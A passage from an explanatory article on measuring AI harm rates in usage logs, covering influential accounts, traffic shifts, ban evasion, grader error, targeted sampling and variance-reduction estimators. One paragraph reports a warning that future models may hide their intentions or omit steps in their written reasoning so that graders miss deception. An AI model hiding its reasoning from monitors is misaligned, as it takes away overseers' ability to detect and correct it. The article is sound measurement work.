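Other results depend more heavily on a few observations. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) searched published economic studies for small sets of observations whose removal would change the conclusion. In a randomized study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of about 16,500 observations changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. In several other studies, removing less than 1% of the data reversed a finding, even where the standard error was small. Some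 findings survived the removal of 5% or even 10%.

Checking every possible set of users would take too long. Broderick and colleagues calculate that trying all sets of four from 400 observations would mean over a billion analyses, or 33 years at one per second. Their method estimates how much each observation contributes to the result, sorts the observations by that estimate, and removes the most influential ones together. For a harm rate, a user's contribution is roughly the deviation already calculated for the delta method, so an analyst can do this by sorting users by that deviation.

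The developer should publish the results both with and without the influential user. That user's harmful conversations did happen, and removing users until a filter looks effective would be cheating. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to apply to a slightly different population, which for a usage log includes next month's users, rather than discarding it.

Removing one account at a time can miss the effect of a person or company with many accounts. The three companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts in total, and removing any one of them would have changed almost nothing. An analyst who suspects that accounts are connected has to remove the whole group at once.

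None of these tests is needed if the intervention is a ban on the account with 300 harmful conversations, because the log already shows that the account supplied 30% of the harm. Its owner might still come back under another name, and the log can't show whether that will happen.

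## What else can move the measured rate?

An analyst who grades enough conversations can rule out chance as the reason a harm rate fell, but that doesn't show that the safety intervention worked. The mix of users may have changed, people may have found ways around the intervention, the grader may have made different mistakes, or the harm may have moved to conversations that nobody samples.

### Changes in traffic

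Harm rates often vary more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5-series models and found that this was true of the median variation. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

Some of the variation within a deployment comes from sources other than users. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments while each model was in service, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those updates from those of changing traffic. For instance, if OpenAI had added an instruction about self-harm in the third week, a lower rate in the fourth could have come from the instruction or from different conversations. Some of the variation is also chance. GPT-5.2's sample had only about ten self-harm failures over a little more than seven weeks,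 or one or two a week.

In another test, Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of traffic better by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own, so that only the conversations differed. In the worst category, the two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5. By comparison, the measured rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell by a factor of 1.6 between the two models.

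When a few clients send most of the traffic, the overall rate depends on how busy each of them is. Xiang and colleagues found that, over 48 hours, the top clients of Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model were fairly steady in everything except how many requests they sent. Those changes in volume largely explained the shifts in the overall log. For example, the average prompt became shorter between midnight and morning as one client with short prompts grew busier. They didn't measure harm, but a harm rate is also an average and can shift in the same way.

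Suppose an API provider has two clients, a companionship app with a harm rate of 20 per 100,000 conversations and a coding tool with a rate of 1 per 100,000. Neither rate changes between January and February.

| Client | January conversations | Harmful | February conversations | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship app | 1,000,000 | 200 | 500,000 | 100 |
| Coding tool | 1,000,000 | 10 | 2,000,000 | 20 |
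| Both | 2,000,000 | 210 | 2,500,000 | 120 |

The overall rate falls from 10.5 to 4.8 per 100,000, a drop of 54%. A shift in the other direction can hide a real improvement. If a new filter cut both clients' rates by 20% but the app grew to three quarters of the traffic, the overall rate would rise to 12.2.

The provider can check for this by weighting each client's February rate by its January share of the traffic, which gives 10.5 again. But the check needs enough harmful conversations from each client to estimate its rate, and it misses changes within a client, such as an influx of teenagers to the companionship app.

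Over longer periods, the traffic can change in many ways. In the year-long log that Nixon and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's models dominated at first and then lost share to newer ones. The typical reply shrank from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to under a hundred, and people who joined later tended to send longer prompts. Comparing early and late months of that year would therefore mean comparing different users doing different things.

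Releasing a new model can also change the traffic. When Anthropic launched a model during MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That would have lowered the old model's rate of this kind of misuse and made the new model's rate start high, whatever safeguards either had. Waiting a week before measuring, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, excludes an initial surge in traffic but not the effect of users who switch permanently.

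### Users who return, leave or rephrase

A ban lowers the harm rate only while the banned person stays away. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied people who came back, using Wikipedia's records of accounts that moderators had traced to the same operator. They found 32,661 cases in which an operator opened a new account after a ban, and analyzed the first case from each of 8,551 operators. The banned accounts in those first cases had a median of 18 days of activity and 15 edits before the ban, compared with four hours and three edits for banned users with no known second account. The people whose bans would lower a harm rate most may therefore be the most likely to return.

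These figures cover only the evaders whom moderators caught. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit statistic that its moderators identify just 10% of them.

Evidence from AI companies about banned users returning is mostly anecdotal. Anthropic found that services reselling access to Claude replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the forbidden traffic with unrelated requests. In a February 2026 letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI described a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts. The system had missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but not how many people were behind them or how many were replacements.

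Banned users who return on new accounts also distort per-user rates. Someone who uses four accounts in a month counts as four harmful users, so frequent bans can raise the measured share of harmful users even when the number of harmful conversations falls.

Other users leave for good. Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in the Great Ban. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6% of the users involved left the site, while those who stayed reduced their average toxicity by 4.1%. About 5% of users became significantly more toxic. According to *The Great Ban* (2024), the people who left had the highest median toxicity, so the site's average would probably have fallen even if nobody who stayed had changed.

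An AI developer could see the same kind of fall if a filter drove away its most harmful users, and the log wouldn't show whether they had stopped or moved to another model. Niverthi and colleagues cite a study of people who moved to the social network Gab after Twitter banned them. They became more active there but lost much of their audience, a loss that a scammer switching chatbots wouldn't face.

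A filter also gives people a reason to rephrase, which can lower the harm rate per conversation even if the filter prevents no harm. Someone who used to get harmful instructions in one conversation might now get three refusals, open a new conversation after each, and succeed on the fourth attempt. Their harm rate falls from 100% to 25%, although they still get the instructions. Unlike the rate per conversation, the number of harmful conversations per user stays at one, so it correctly shows no improvement.

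It is unclear how often people do this. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined whether refusals provoke negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, another public collection of chats. In its samples of 1,000 responses, under 1% from WildChat and about 2.5% from LMSYS were refusals, which is too few to learn much about how people react. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a small pilot study, describes users who gave up, switched tools or kept trying after an inadequate answer, but it covers failures of every kind. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, users felt frustrated, insulted and watched when the model wrongly treated their intentions as risky. A developer would need to know what share of blocked users leave and what share rephrase, and these studies don't provide either figure.

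### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss harmful conversations and can flag harmless ones. Its *recall* is the share of harmful conversations that it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly marks as harmful. Dobi and colleagues give the formula that connects these to the measured rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

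Suppose 5 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a grader flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. Even with such an accurate grader, the measured rate is 15 per 100,000, and two thirds of the flagged conversations are harmless. If a new model halves the true rate to 2.5 per 100,000, the false positives stay the same, so the measured rate falls only to 12.5, a drop of 17% instead of 50%.

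The absolute fall of 2.5 per 100,000 is still correct, provided the false positive rate hasn't changed. But the false positives add noise, so an 80% chance of detecting this fall would take about 3.5 million graded conversations per group, compared with 0.9 million for a perfect grader.

False positives matter most when harm is rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. With 90% recall and the false positive rate above, the measured rate would be too high for any harm that occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000, and too low for more common harms.

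An analyst who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it turns 15 per 100,000 back into 5 and 12.5 back into 2.5.

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the error rates by comparing the grader's decisions with people's, and small false positive rates are hard to estimate. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, this grader would make one mistake on average. It has a 37% chance of making none, which would leave the corrected rate at 15, and a 26% chance of making two or more, which would make the corrected rate negative. People would have to check a million harmless conversations to estimate the false positive rate to within about 1 per 100,000. The confidence interval that Lee and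 colleagues propose would be wide because it includes this uncertainty.

Having people check only the conversations that the grader flagged takes much less work. A sample of 200,000 would contain about 30 of these, 10 of them truly harmful. The check removes the false positives but can't find the cases that the grader missed.

Missed cases distort comparisons less. If recall is 50% both before and after an intervention and there are no false positives, both measured rates are half the true ones and the percentage change is correct. The rates themselves are still wrong, and a low measured rate can be very misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that graded AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one data set it flagged nothing, which is almost no evidence about the true rate. If a grader catches one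 harmful conversation in five, the rule-of-three limit for a sample of 200,000 with none flagged rises from 1.5 to 7.5 per 100,000.

Recall can also change when the model being evaluated changes. OpenAI's graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions. The measured rate of deception would then fall even if the model deceived people just as often.

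### One mistake, thousands of times

The error formulas use average rates, but a grader's mistakes aren't spread evenly over the log. A grader that misjudges one prompt will usually misjudge near-copies of it, and these are common in API traffic. Anthropic found variations of a single prompt sent tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

Suppose a veterinary software company uses the same template every time it asks a model to check euthanasia doses, and the grader misclassifies these requests as questions about suicide. In a log of 100 million conversations, 20,000 such requests add 20 per 100,000 to the measured self-harm rate. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, the measured rate is 25. When the company switches to another provider, the measured rate falls by 80%. A developer that had just released a new safety filter might well attribute the drop to the filter.

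A random sample of 200,000 conversations would contain about 40 of these false positives, enough to look like solid evidence. But they all come from the grader misjudging one template. The Rogan–Gladen correction would also fail if the analyst had estimated the false positive rate on conversations without the template. Counting flagged conversations by user and by similar wording would quickly expose the problem.

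Similarly, when widely viewed items keep appearing among the violations from one day to the next at Pinterest, experts decide whether each one is an unclear case under the policy, a new threat or a false detection. Dobi and colleagues report that, for many policies, daily changes depend more on labeling decisions and shifts in topic than on sampling error, so labeling more items wouldn't make those measurements more reliable.

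### Changing the grader

If the grader changes between two periods, its error rates probably change too. If the true rate stays at 5 per 100,000 but a more accurate grader lowers the false positive rate from 10 per 100,000 to 5, the measured rate falls from 15 to 10, a one-third drop with no change in actual harm.

Current models differ enough that switching the grading model can change the measured harm rate. On Pinterest's test set for one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher. Revising the grading prompt or the definition of harm can have the same effect.

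Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may make different mistakes on different models' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two graders recognized correct answers to exam questions, using recall minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In that test, correcting both models' results with the grader's error rates for just one of them confidently ranked the better model below the worse one.

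A harm grader could make similar errors if, for example, a new model explains its refusals by describing the dangerous thing it won't help with. So the analyst has to check the grader against human judgments separately for each model.

A developer that replaces its grader can also run the new one on old conversations, but only if it has kept them. Pinterest periodically relabels past samples, and OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult prompts after changing its graders.

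Clerical errors can matter as much as grading errors. Before comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000. The correct figure was 267.7, and they found the mistake only after seeing the results.

### Traffic outside the sample

A harm rate can also fall because harmful conversations move to traffic the analyst doesn't measure. The rates from Williams and colleagues, for example, exclude Enterprise and API traffic, temporary chats, users who don't share their data, and conversations with attachments.

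These exclusions could bias the rate in either direction. Enterprise users may misuse ChatGPT less than others, since their employers can discipline them. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats or refuse to share data. Williams and colleagues give no harm rates for the excluded traffic, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

A constant bias would affect the level of the measured rate more than its trend, but an intervention can change which conversations are excluded. Suppose 20 million eligible conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, a rate of 5 per 100,000. OpenAI then warns the users responsible, and 300 of the harmful conversations move to temporary chats, which are excluded. The measured rate falls by 30%, to 3.5 per 100,000, although the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed. The developer can also change the coverage. OpenAI left out attachments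 because of a technical limitation, and if it fixes that, later rates will include a kind of conversation that earlier ones didn't.

Privacy protections can remove the users who most affect the measured rate in a heavy-tailed log. *Clio* (2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups similar Claude conversations and summarizes each group, so that analysts can study usage without reading individual chats. The system keeps a group only if it exceeds a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. These minimums make it harder to learn about a particular person, but they would also hide a new type of misuse by one account, even if that account had 5,000 such conversations.

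The account minimum can also make old misuse look new. If the minimum were 20 accounts and Anthropic banned that one user, who then returned with 25, the group could first appear in the results just after the ban.

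## Which sampling methods and estimators reduce the noise?

Better statistics can get more information from the conversations in the measured traffic, but they can't recover harmful conversations that have moved out of it. Targeted sampling and classifier-based estimates reduce the noise from grading only a small part of a log. Other methods, such as capping and adjusting for past behavior, reduce the noise from a few very active users, though some do so by changing what the rate measures.

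### Sampling likely harms more often

When harm is rare, graders of a uniform sample spend nearly all their effort on harmless conversations. *Importance sampling* shifts that effort toward conversations that are more likely to be harmful. A classifier that takes little compute gives every conversation in the log a risk score, and the analyst samples high-scoring conversations at a higher rate. To correct for this oversampling, the analyst weights each harmful conversation by one divided by its chance of being sampled, which is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

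Suppose a log of 100 million conversations contains 5,000 harmful ones, and a classifier gives high scores to 1 million conversations, including 4,000 of the harmful ones. The analyst can grade 200,000 conversations and samples 100,000 from the high-scoring group and 100,000 from the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Harmful | Chance of entering the sample | Harmful in an average sample | Each counts as | Estimated total |
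|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1 million | 4,000 | 1 in 10 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Low score | 99 million | 1,000 | 1 in 990 | About 1 | 990 | 1,000 |

On average, the estimate equals the true count of 5,000 harmful conversations, or 5 per 100,000. A uniform sample of the same size would contain about ten harmful conversations and have a relative error of 32%. The targeted sample contains 40 times as many, but its relative error falls only to 20%. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one more harmful conversation adds 990 to the estimate.

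About 36% of such samples contain no harmful low-scoring conversations. The estimate from those samples is about 4 per 100,000, with a narrow 95% interval of roughly 3.6 to 4.4 that excludes the true rate.

Liu's 2019 account of how YouTube measured rule-breaking videos gives a better way to divide the sample, which is to sample each group at a rate proportional to the square root of its harm rate. The high-scoring group's harm rate is about 400 times the other's, so the analyst should sample it at 20 times the rate, grading about 33,000 high-scoring conversations and 167,000 low-scoring ones. The sample then contains only about 136 harmful conversations, but the relative error falls to 17%, as low as a uniform sample of 700,000 would give.

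At YouTube, importance sampling more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%. Enlarging a uniform sample to include three times as many violating videos would have narrowed the interval by about 42%. Importance sampling narrowed it less because most of the extra videos had little weight in the estimate.

Liu also describes two safeguards. The first is to draw 10% to 50% of the sample without using the classifier's scores, because people who break the rules may learn to upload videos that it misses. With a 10% share, no video can count for more than ten times what it would in a uniform sample. The second is to group videos by score and divide by the number reviewed in each group, not the number planned. This prevents bias when reviewers start with the highest scores and haven't finished the rest.

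Neither safeguard fixes the overly narrow intervals. In one of Liu's simulations, samples of 1,000 with no violations in the low-risk group had standard errors 40% too small on average. In another, the usual intervals were unreliable until the sample reached about 100,000. A version of the Wilson interval that combines separate score groups did better.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method draws replies from a less safe model and reweights them to estimate the original model's rate. This method addresses the randomness of a model's replies, not the choice of which logged conversations to grade.

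### Pinterest's system

The system that Dobi and colleagues built at Pinterest samples images every day and has language models label them. An image's chance of selection is proportional to

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

where ν and γ control how much views and risk scores matter, and ε is a tiny constant that gives even the lowest-scoring images some chance. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. The estimated share of views that went to violating images is

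Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p),

where C is an image's number of views, Y is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not, p is its chance of selection on each draw, and the sums cover the sampled images. Since p is proportional to views times score, the views cancel out. Each sampled image therefore counts in inverse proportion to its score, so one with a score of 0.1 counts eight times as much as one with a score of 0.8.

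Using the scores raised the share of sampled images that violated the policy by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues don't report how much the intervals narrowed in production, but they do report it for a simulation with 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%.

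With γ at 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. At the higher setting, an image with a score of 0.1 gets over 6,500 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9, so a few low-scoring images determine the result. The 10,000 labels were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals became 27% to 63% wider. Grader mistakes are more serious, because one false positive with a low score can count as much as many real violations. Any correction for grader error has to use error rates measured on images sampled in the same way.

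### How rare is too rare?

Dobi and colleagues report that their system can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5% in three policy areas, using 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day respectively. For planning, they approximate the minimum detectable effect as 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of positive labels per day. Detecting a 5% change therefore takes about 900 positive labels a day, and a 6.5% change takes about 530.

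Pinterest keeps the rates confidential. If the approximation were exact, at least 8% of views would violate the policy in the area with 10,000 labels, and at least 0.5% in the area with 100,000. The true rates may be several times lower, because the approximation leaves out the benefit of targeting. Even so, these violations are probably much more common than GPT-5.2's self-harm failures, which occur at a rate of 5 per 100,000.

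If 5 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a uniform sample would need about 18 million graded conversations a day to contain 900 harmful ones. Pinterest's system labels just over a million items a day. A developer that graded a million conversations a day could detect a weekly change of about 20%, or about 11% if targeting worked as well as in the example with 100 million conversations. However, a sample targeted at self-harm would do little to improve estimates of fraud.

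Dobi and colleagues call their approximation a best case because it treats each day's error as independent. If the errors on any two days of the same week had a correlation of 0.3, the minimum detectable effect would be two thirds larger, rising from 6% to 10%. Pinterest therefore checks its figures against past fluctuations. In a usage log, one heavy abuser who is active all week would make the daily errors correlated.

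Facebook had less success with rarer violations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes policies that only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items violate. Facebook could label about 1,000 items per policy per day, and on many days it found no violations among them, even with targeted sampling. It pooled labels over 30 days and reported an upper limit instead of a best estimate. For a policy with a true rate of 3 in 10,000, the 95% interval from 30,000 labels was about 4 in 10,000 wide, so a new safeguard could have halved the violations without clearly changing the measured rate.

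*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes severe but very rare problems, such as those involving child safety, as "not measurable in terms of prevalence". A developer may learn more about such harms by investigating individual cases than by estimating a rate.

### Using classifier scores instead of labels

Experiments need even more labels than monitoring, because every group in every experiment needs its own sample. Xu and colleagues estimate that labeling all of Pinterest's experiments daily would take around a billion labels per category per year. They instead use a *surrogate measure*, which replaces most of the labels with scores from a classifier that costs little to run.

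The method starts with one labeled sample from the whole platform, which shows how often content in each score range belongs to the category. For each experimental group, the system calculates the share of views in each range, multiplies each share by that range's rate, and adds up the results. The rates and shares below are invented.

| Score range | Rate in the labeled sample | Share of control views | Share of treatment views |
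|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 90% | 91% |
| Medium | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| High | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Estimated rate for the group | | 1.69% | 1.09% |

If the true rate for high scores were 50%, not 60%, both groups' estimates would be too high, but the estimated reduction would change only from 0.60 to 0.50 percentage points. Much of the error in the labeled sample cancels out when the analyst compares the groups, which is how the surrogate could detect a 4% reduction that direct labeling missed.

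Pinterest has used the surrogate since January 2026, for about 100 experiments a day. In about 300 audits, its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labeling 92% of the time, which is good because the direct estimate has sampling error too. But the audits covered individual rates, and an experiment depends on the difference between two rates.

The differences agreed less well in the one experiment with a large effect, which filtered out two categories of content. The surrogate estimated a reduction of 27% for the first category and 36% for the second, compared with 19% and 24% from direct labeling. The surrogate's estimate of 0.87% for the second category after filtering is just below the direct-labeling interval of 0.91% to 1.11%, although Xu and colleagues state that all of the surrogate's estimates fell within the intervals from direct labeling.

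One possible reason is that the filter removed content based on the same scores that the surrogate uses. If some of the replacement content belonged to the category but had low scores, the surrogate would miss it. This problem could be worse for an AI developer. If a filter blocks high-scoring conversations and people rephrase their requests until the scores drop, the surrogate will show less harm even if people still get what they wanted.

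Xu and colleagues also discuss how the surrogate can fail when the same score means different things in different contexts. For example, an art image may be more likely to be AI-generated than a home decoration image with the same score, so a single set of rates would be wrong for both. A new model could cause this problem for AI developers, because a classifier trained on the old model's replies might score the new model's replies differently. A surrogate is therefore safer for testing an account-level restriction than for comparing two models, unless the developer labels a separate sample for each model.

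The other failure occurs when a score range contains too few positive labels to estimate its rate. Pinterest reduces this problem by merging neighboring ranges. In the log of 100 million conversations, the low-scoring group had a fifth of the harm but a harm rate of only 1 per 100,000. Finding 100 harmful conversations there would require labeling about 10 million.

### Averaging users' rates

Targeted sampling and surrogates shrink only the rarity term of the two-term error formula. They don't reduce the noise from differences between users. With 200,000 graded conversations and moderately concentrated harm (c = 3), targeting as effective as in the example would cut the relative error from 32% to 17% if there are 10,000 effective users, but only from 59% to 53% if there are 36.

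The earlier example helps show what other methods do. One automated account sends 1% of the traffic and has half of the harmful conversations, while a million other users split the rest. If the log holds 100 million conversations and 5,000 are harmful, the account has 2,500 of them. The harm rate is 5 per 100,000, and it would fall to about 2.5 if the account left.

The analyst could calculate each user's harm rate separately and average the results. The automated account then has the same weight as any other user, one in a million, and the average is 2.5 per 100,000 with or without it. The original rate gives more weight to more active users, so it describes the typical conversation, while this average describes the typical user's conversations.

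*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (Nie, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows that whether the original rate or the average of users' rates is less noisy depends on how similar each user's observations are. If they are independent, the original rate is less noisy because it gives every observation equal weight. If they are identical, a thousand observations from one user are no more informative than one, so the average of users' rates is less noisy. In one of the paper's simulations, the two were equally noisy when the correlation between a user's observations was 0.3.

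Correlations in harm labels are usually far lower than that. Nie and colleagues show that noise is lowest when a user with n observations and correlation ρ gets a weight of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.00045, as in the earlier example with 36 effective users, someone with 100 conversations should count as about 96 and someone with a million as about 2,200. But the formula assumes that everyone has the same expected rate, which isn't true of the automated account, whose rate is 100 times everyone else's.

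The two averages can even move in opposite directions, which Nie and colleagues say has happened in real experiments at eBay. They illustrate this with two types of user:

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| User type 1 | 200 of 300 (67%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| User type 2 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All observations together | 64% | 54% |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 67% |

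Both types have higher rates in the treatment group, but the overall rate falls because most of that group's observations come from the type with lower rates. Nie and colleagues recommend analyzing each type separately when this happens.

### Capping each user's contribution

An analyst can keep the original rate but limit how much any one user adds to it. If each user's harmful conversations count only up to ten, the automated account contributes ten instead of 2,500, and the rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000. Statisticians call this *winsorization*. According to *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026), it reduces variance but changes what is estimated to the effect on the capped data.

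When a treatment works mainly on heavy users, a single cap for everyone can remove much more of the effect than separate caps for groups of similar users. *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data* (2026) simulated a treatment that affected only the top of the distribution. A single cap removed 56% of the effect, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time. Setting a separate cap within each of 20 groups removed 16% of the effect, and the intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The standard deviation of the estimate still fell by about two thirds.

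The same simulation tested weights that give less influence to noisier groups of users. These weights removed 99.9% of the effect and produced a very small standard error. An analyst who chose the method with the narrowest interval would have concluded with high confidence that the treatment had no effect.

The cap can also create false positives. Analysts often set it at a high percentile of the data, and that percentile varies a lot between samples when the tail is heavy. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* warns that the cap could then differ between the treatment and control groups. Using one cap for both groups, set in advance from earlier data, avoids this.

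### Stratifying by activity

*Stratification* divides users into groups, or strata, by their past activity and randomly assigns half of each stratum to the new filter. The treatment and control groups then have equal numbers of heavy users, and the experiment still estimates the same average effect. However, *On the Benefit of Blocking* finds that stratification removes only about 6% of the variance with the number of strata analysts commonly use. Users in the top stratum still differ greatly from one another, and an account far larger than any other has no similar account to put in the other group.

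*Post-stratification* makes a similar correction after the experiment. The analyst estimates the effect within each stratum, then averages the estimates, weighting each by its stratum's share of all users. At ShareChat, Pokharna and colleagues combined this with an adjustment for past spending and report that the variance fell by more than 99%.

That figure overstates the benefit. If the measured effect had stayed the same size, such a fall in variance would have made the z-statistics at least ten times as large, but they typically rose by about 36%. Pokharna and colleagues explain that giving the biggest spenders less weight also shrinks the measured effect. They describe the method as unbiased for the average effect on all users, but relatively insensitive to effects that occur only among the biggest spenders. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the average effect includes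 any change in those users' spending.

Pokharna and colleagues advise against the method when an experiment is meant to affect the biggest spenders. In one of their more than 40 experiments, where the whole effect was among those users, the method increased the variance.

### Adjusting for past behavior

*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED, which uses each user's behavior before the experiment to remove predictable differences between groups. The analyst adjusts each user's result by subtracting θ times the difference between that user's past value and the average past value. The best θ is the covariance of past and present values divided by the variance of past values. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows that this adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction equal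 to the squared correlation between past and present values and leaves the estimate unbiased. The reduction is 49% at a correlation of 0.7 and 81% at 0.9.

CUPED would help with the earlier example in which one account had 300 of 1,000 harmful conversations and a useless filter appeared to cut harm by 46%. If the account also had about 300 harmful conversations in the month before the experiment, its group started with about 300 more than the other group. Subtracting that difference would remove nearly all of the false effect. Unlike a cap, this would still count any change the filter made to the account's behavior.

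But CUPED can't adjust for an account with no history, and people who return after a ban often use new accounts. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that past data is often missing or unrelated to the result, and that some measures are so skewed that even a very large reduction in variance isn't enough. When harms are rare, a graded sample also contains no past harmful conversations for most users. The analyst could use past classifier scores instead, because the adjustment stays unbiased with any measure that the experiment couldn't have affected.

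More complex versions can do better. Jin and Ba used machine learning to predict users' results from many past measures, which reduced the variance of ratios by up to 80% in real LinkedIn experiments. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *STATE*, point out that extreme values weaken the link between past and present behavior. Their method gives those values less influence, and it roughly halved the variance compared with two leading alternatives on heavy-tailed data from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It might miss effects on the heaviest users, as capping does.

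*Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system for experiments on business contracts. Like API clients, these contracts are few and unequal in size. The system uses CUPED by default and also offers stratification and capping. Large API clients usually have a long history, so CUPED may work better for API traffic than for anonymous chatbot users.

### Median-of-means

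The *median-of-means* method randomly divides users into blocks, calculates the average in each block, and takes the median of those averages. One extreme user can distort only one block. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that the method protects much better against very large errors than an ordinary average does, if the variance is finite.

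The protection from median-of-means matters mainly at very high confidence levels. For 95% confidence, the theorem uses 24 blocks and guarantees an error of at most 9.8 standard errors of the ordinary average, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary average. Median-of-means has the better guarantee only above about 99.4% confidence. With many blocks and moderately well-behaved data, its variance is also 57% higher than the ordinary average's.

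If the variance is infinite, the error of median-of-means shrinks at about the slow rate described earlier for power laws. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no other method can guarantee a faster rate without further assumptions. Changing the estimator can therefore help an analyst avoid some very large errors, but making the typical error much smaller still requires many more users.

In the log with the automated account, 23 of the 24 blocks would have rates of about 2.5 per 100,000, so the median would be about 2.5, half the log's actual rate. The theorem allows for an error this large, because one account with 2,500 harmful conversations makes the standard error about half the average.

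### When the heaviest users are the problem

The main objection to reducing the influence of heavy users is that they may be the people the developer most wants to stop. The automated account might belong to a fraud operation with thousands of victims. Excluding most of its 2,500 harmful conversations would make the rate steadier, but it would also leave out half of the harm.

Developers can answer this objection by reporting two rates, one that counts every conversation equally and one that limits each user's influence. Pokharna and colleagues show ShareChat's teams both the raw and the adjusted results, so that a disagreement between the two reveals an effect among the biggest spenders. Nie and colleagues also consider both kinds of average useful in final reports. The table shows how two filters would affect the rates per 100,000 conversations in the example.

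| Method | No filter | Filter stops only the automated account's harm | Filter halves everyone else's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation counts equally | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Average of users' rates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| At most ten harmful conversations per user | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Median-of-means | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The first filter prevented half of the harm, but a developer who looked only at the lower three rows would conclude that it did nothing. The second filter protected far more users, yet it looks less effective than the first if the developer sees only the top row. One rate of each kind is enough to distinguish the two filters.

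Reporting both doesn't reduce the noise in the top row. If the automated account left, the rates would match those in the first filter's column, so the developer would still have to examine the account to learn why its harm had stopped.

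## Can replaying past conversations with a new model give a clearer answer?

If an automated account's harmful conversations stop the week a developer releases a new model, the developer can't tell from the harm rate whether the account left or the new model refused its requests. The developer could find out more by giving the account's old conversations to both models and grading the replies. *Deployment simulation* does the same with a random sample of conversations from all accounts, usually to predict a new model's harm rates before its release.

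### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues simulated the deployment of GPT-5.4 with conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, in five steps:

1. They drew a random sample of user messages. For each one, they kept the conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and discarded everything after it.
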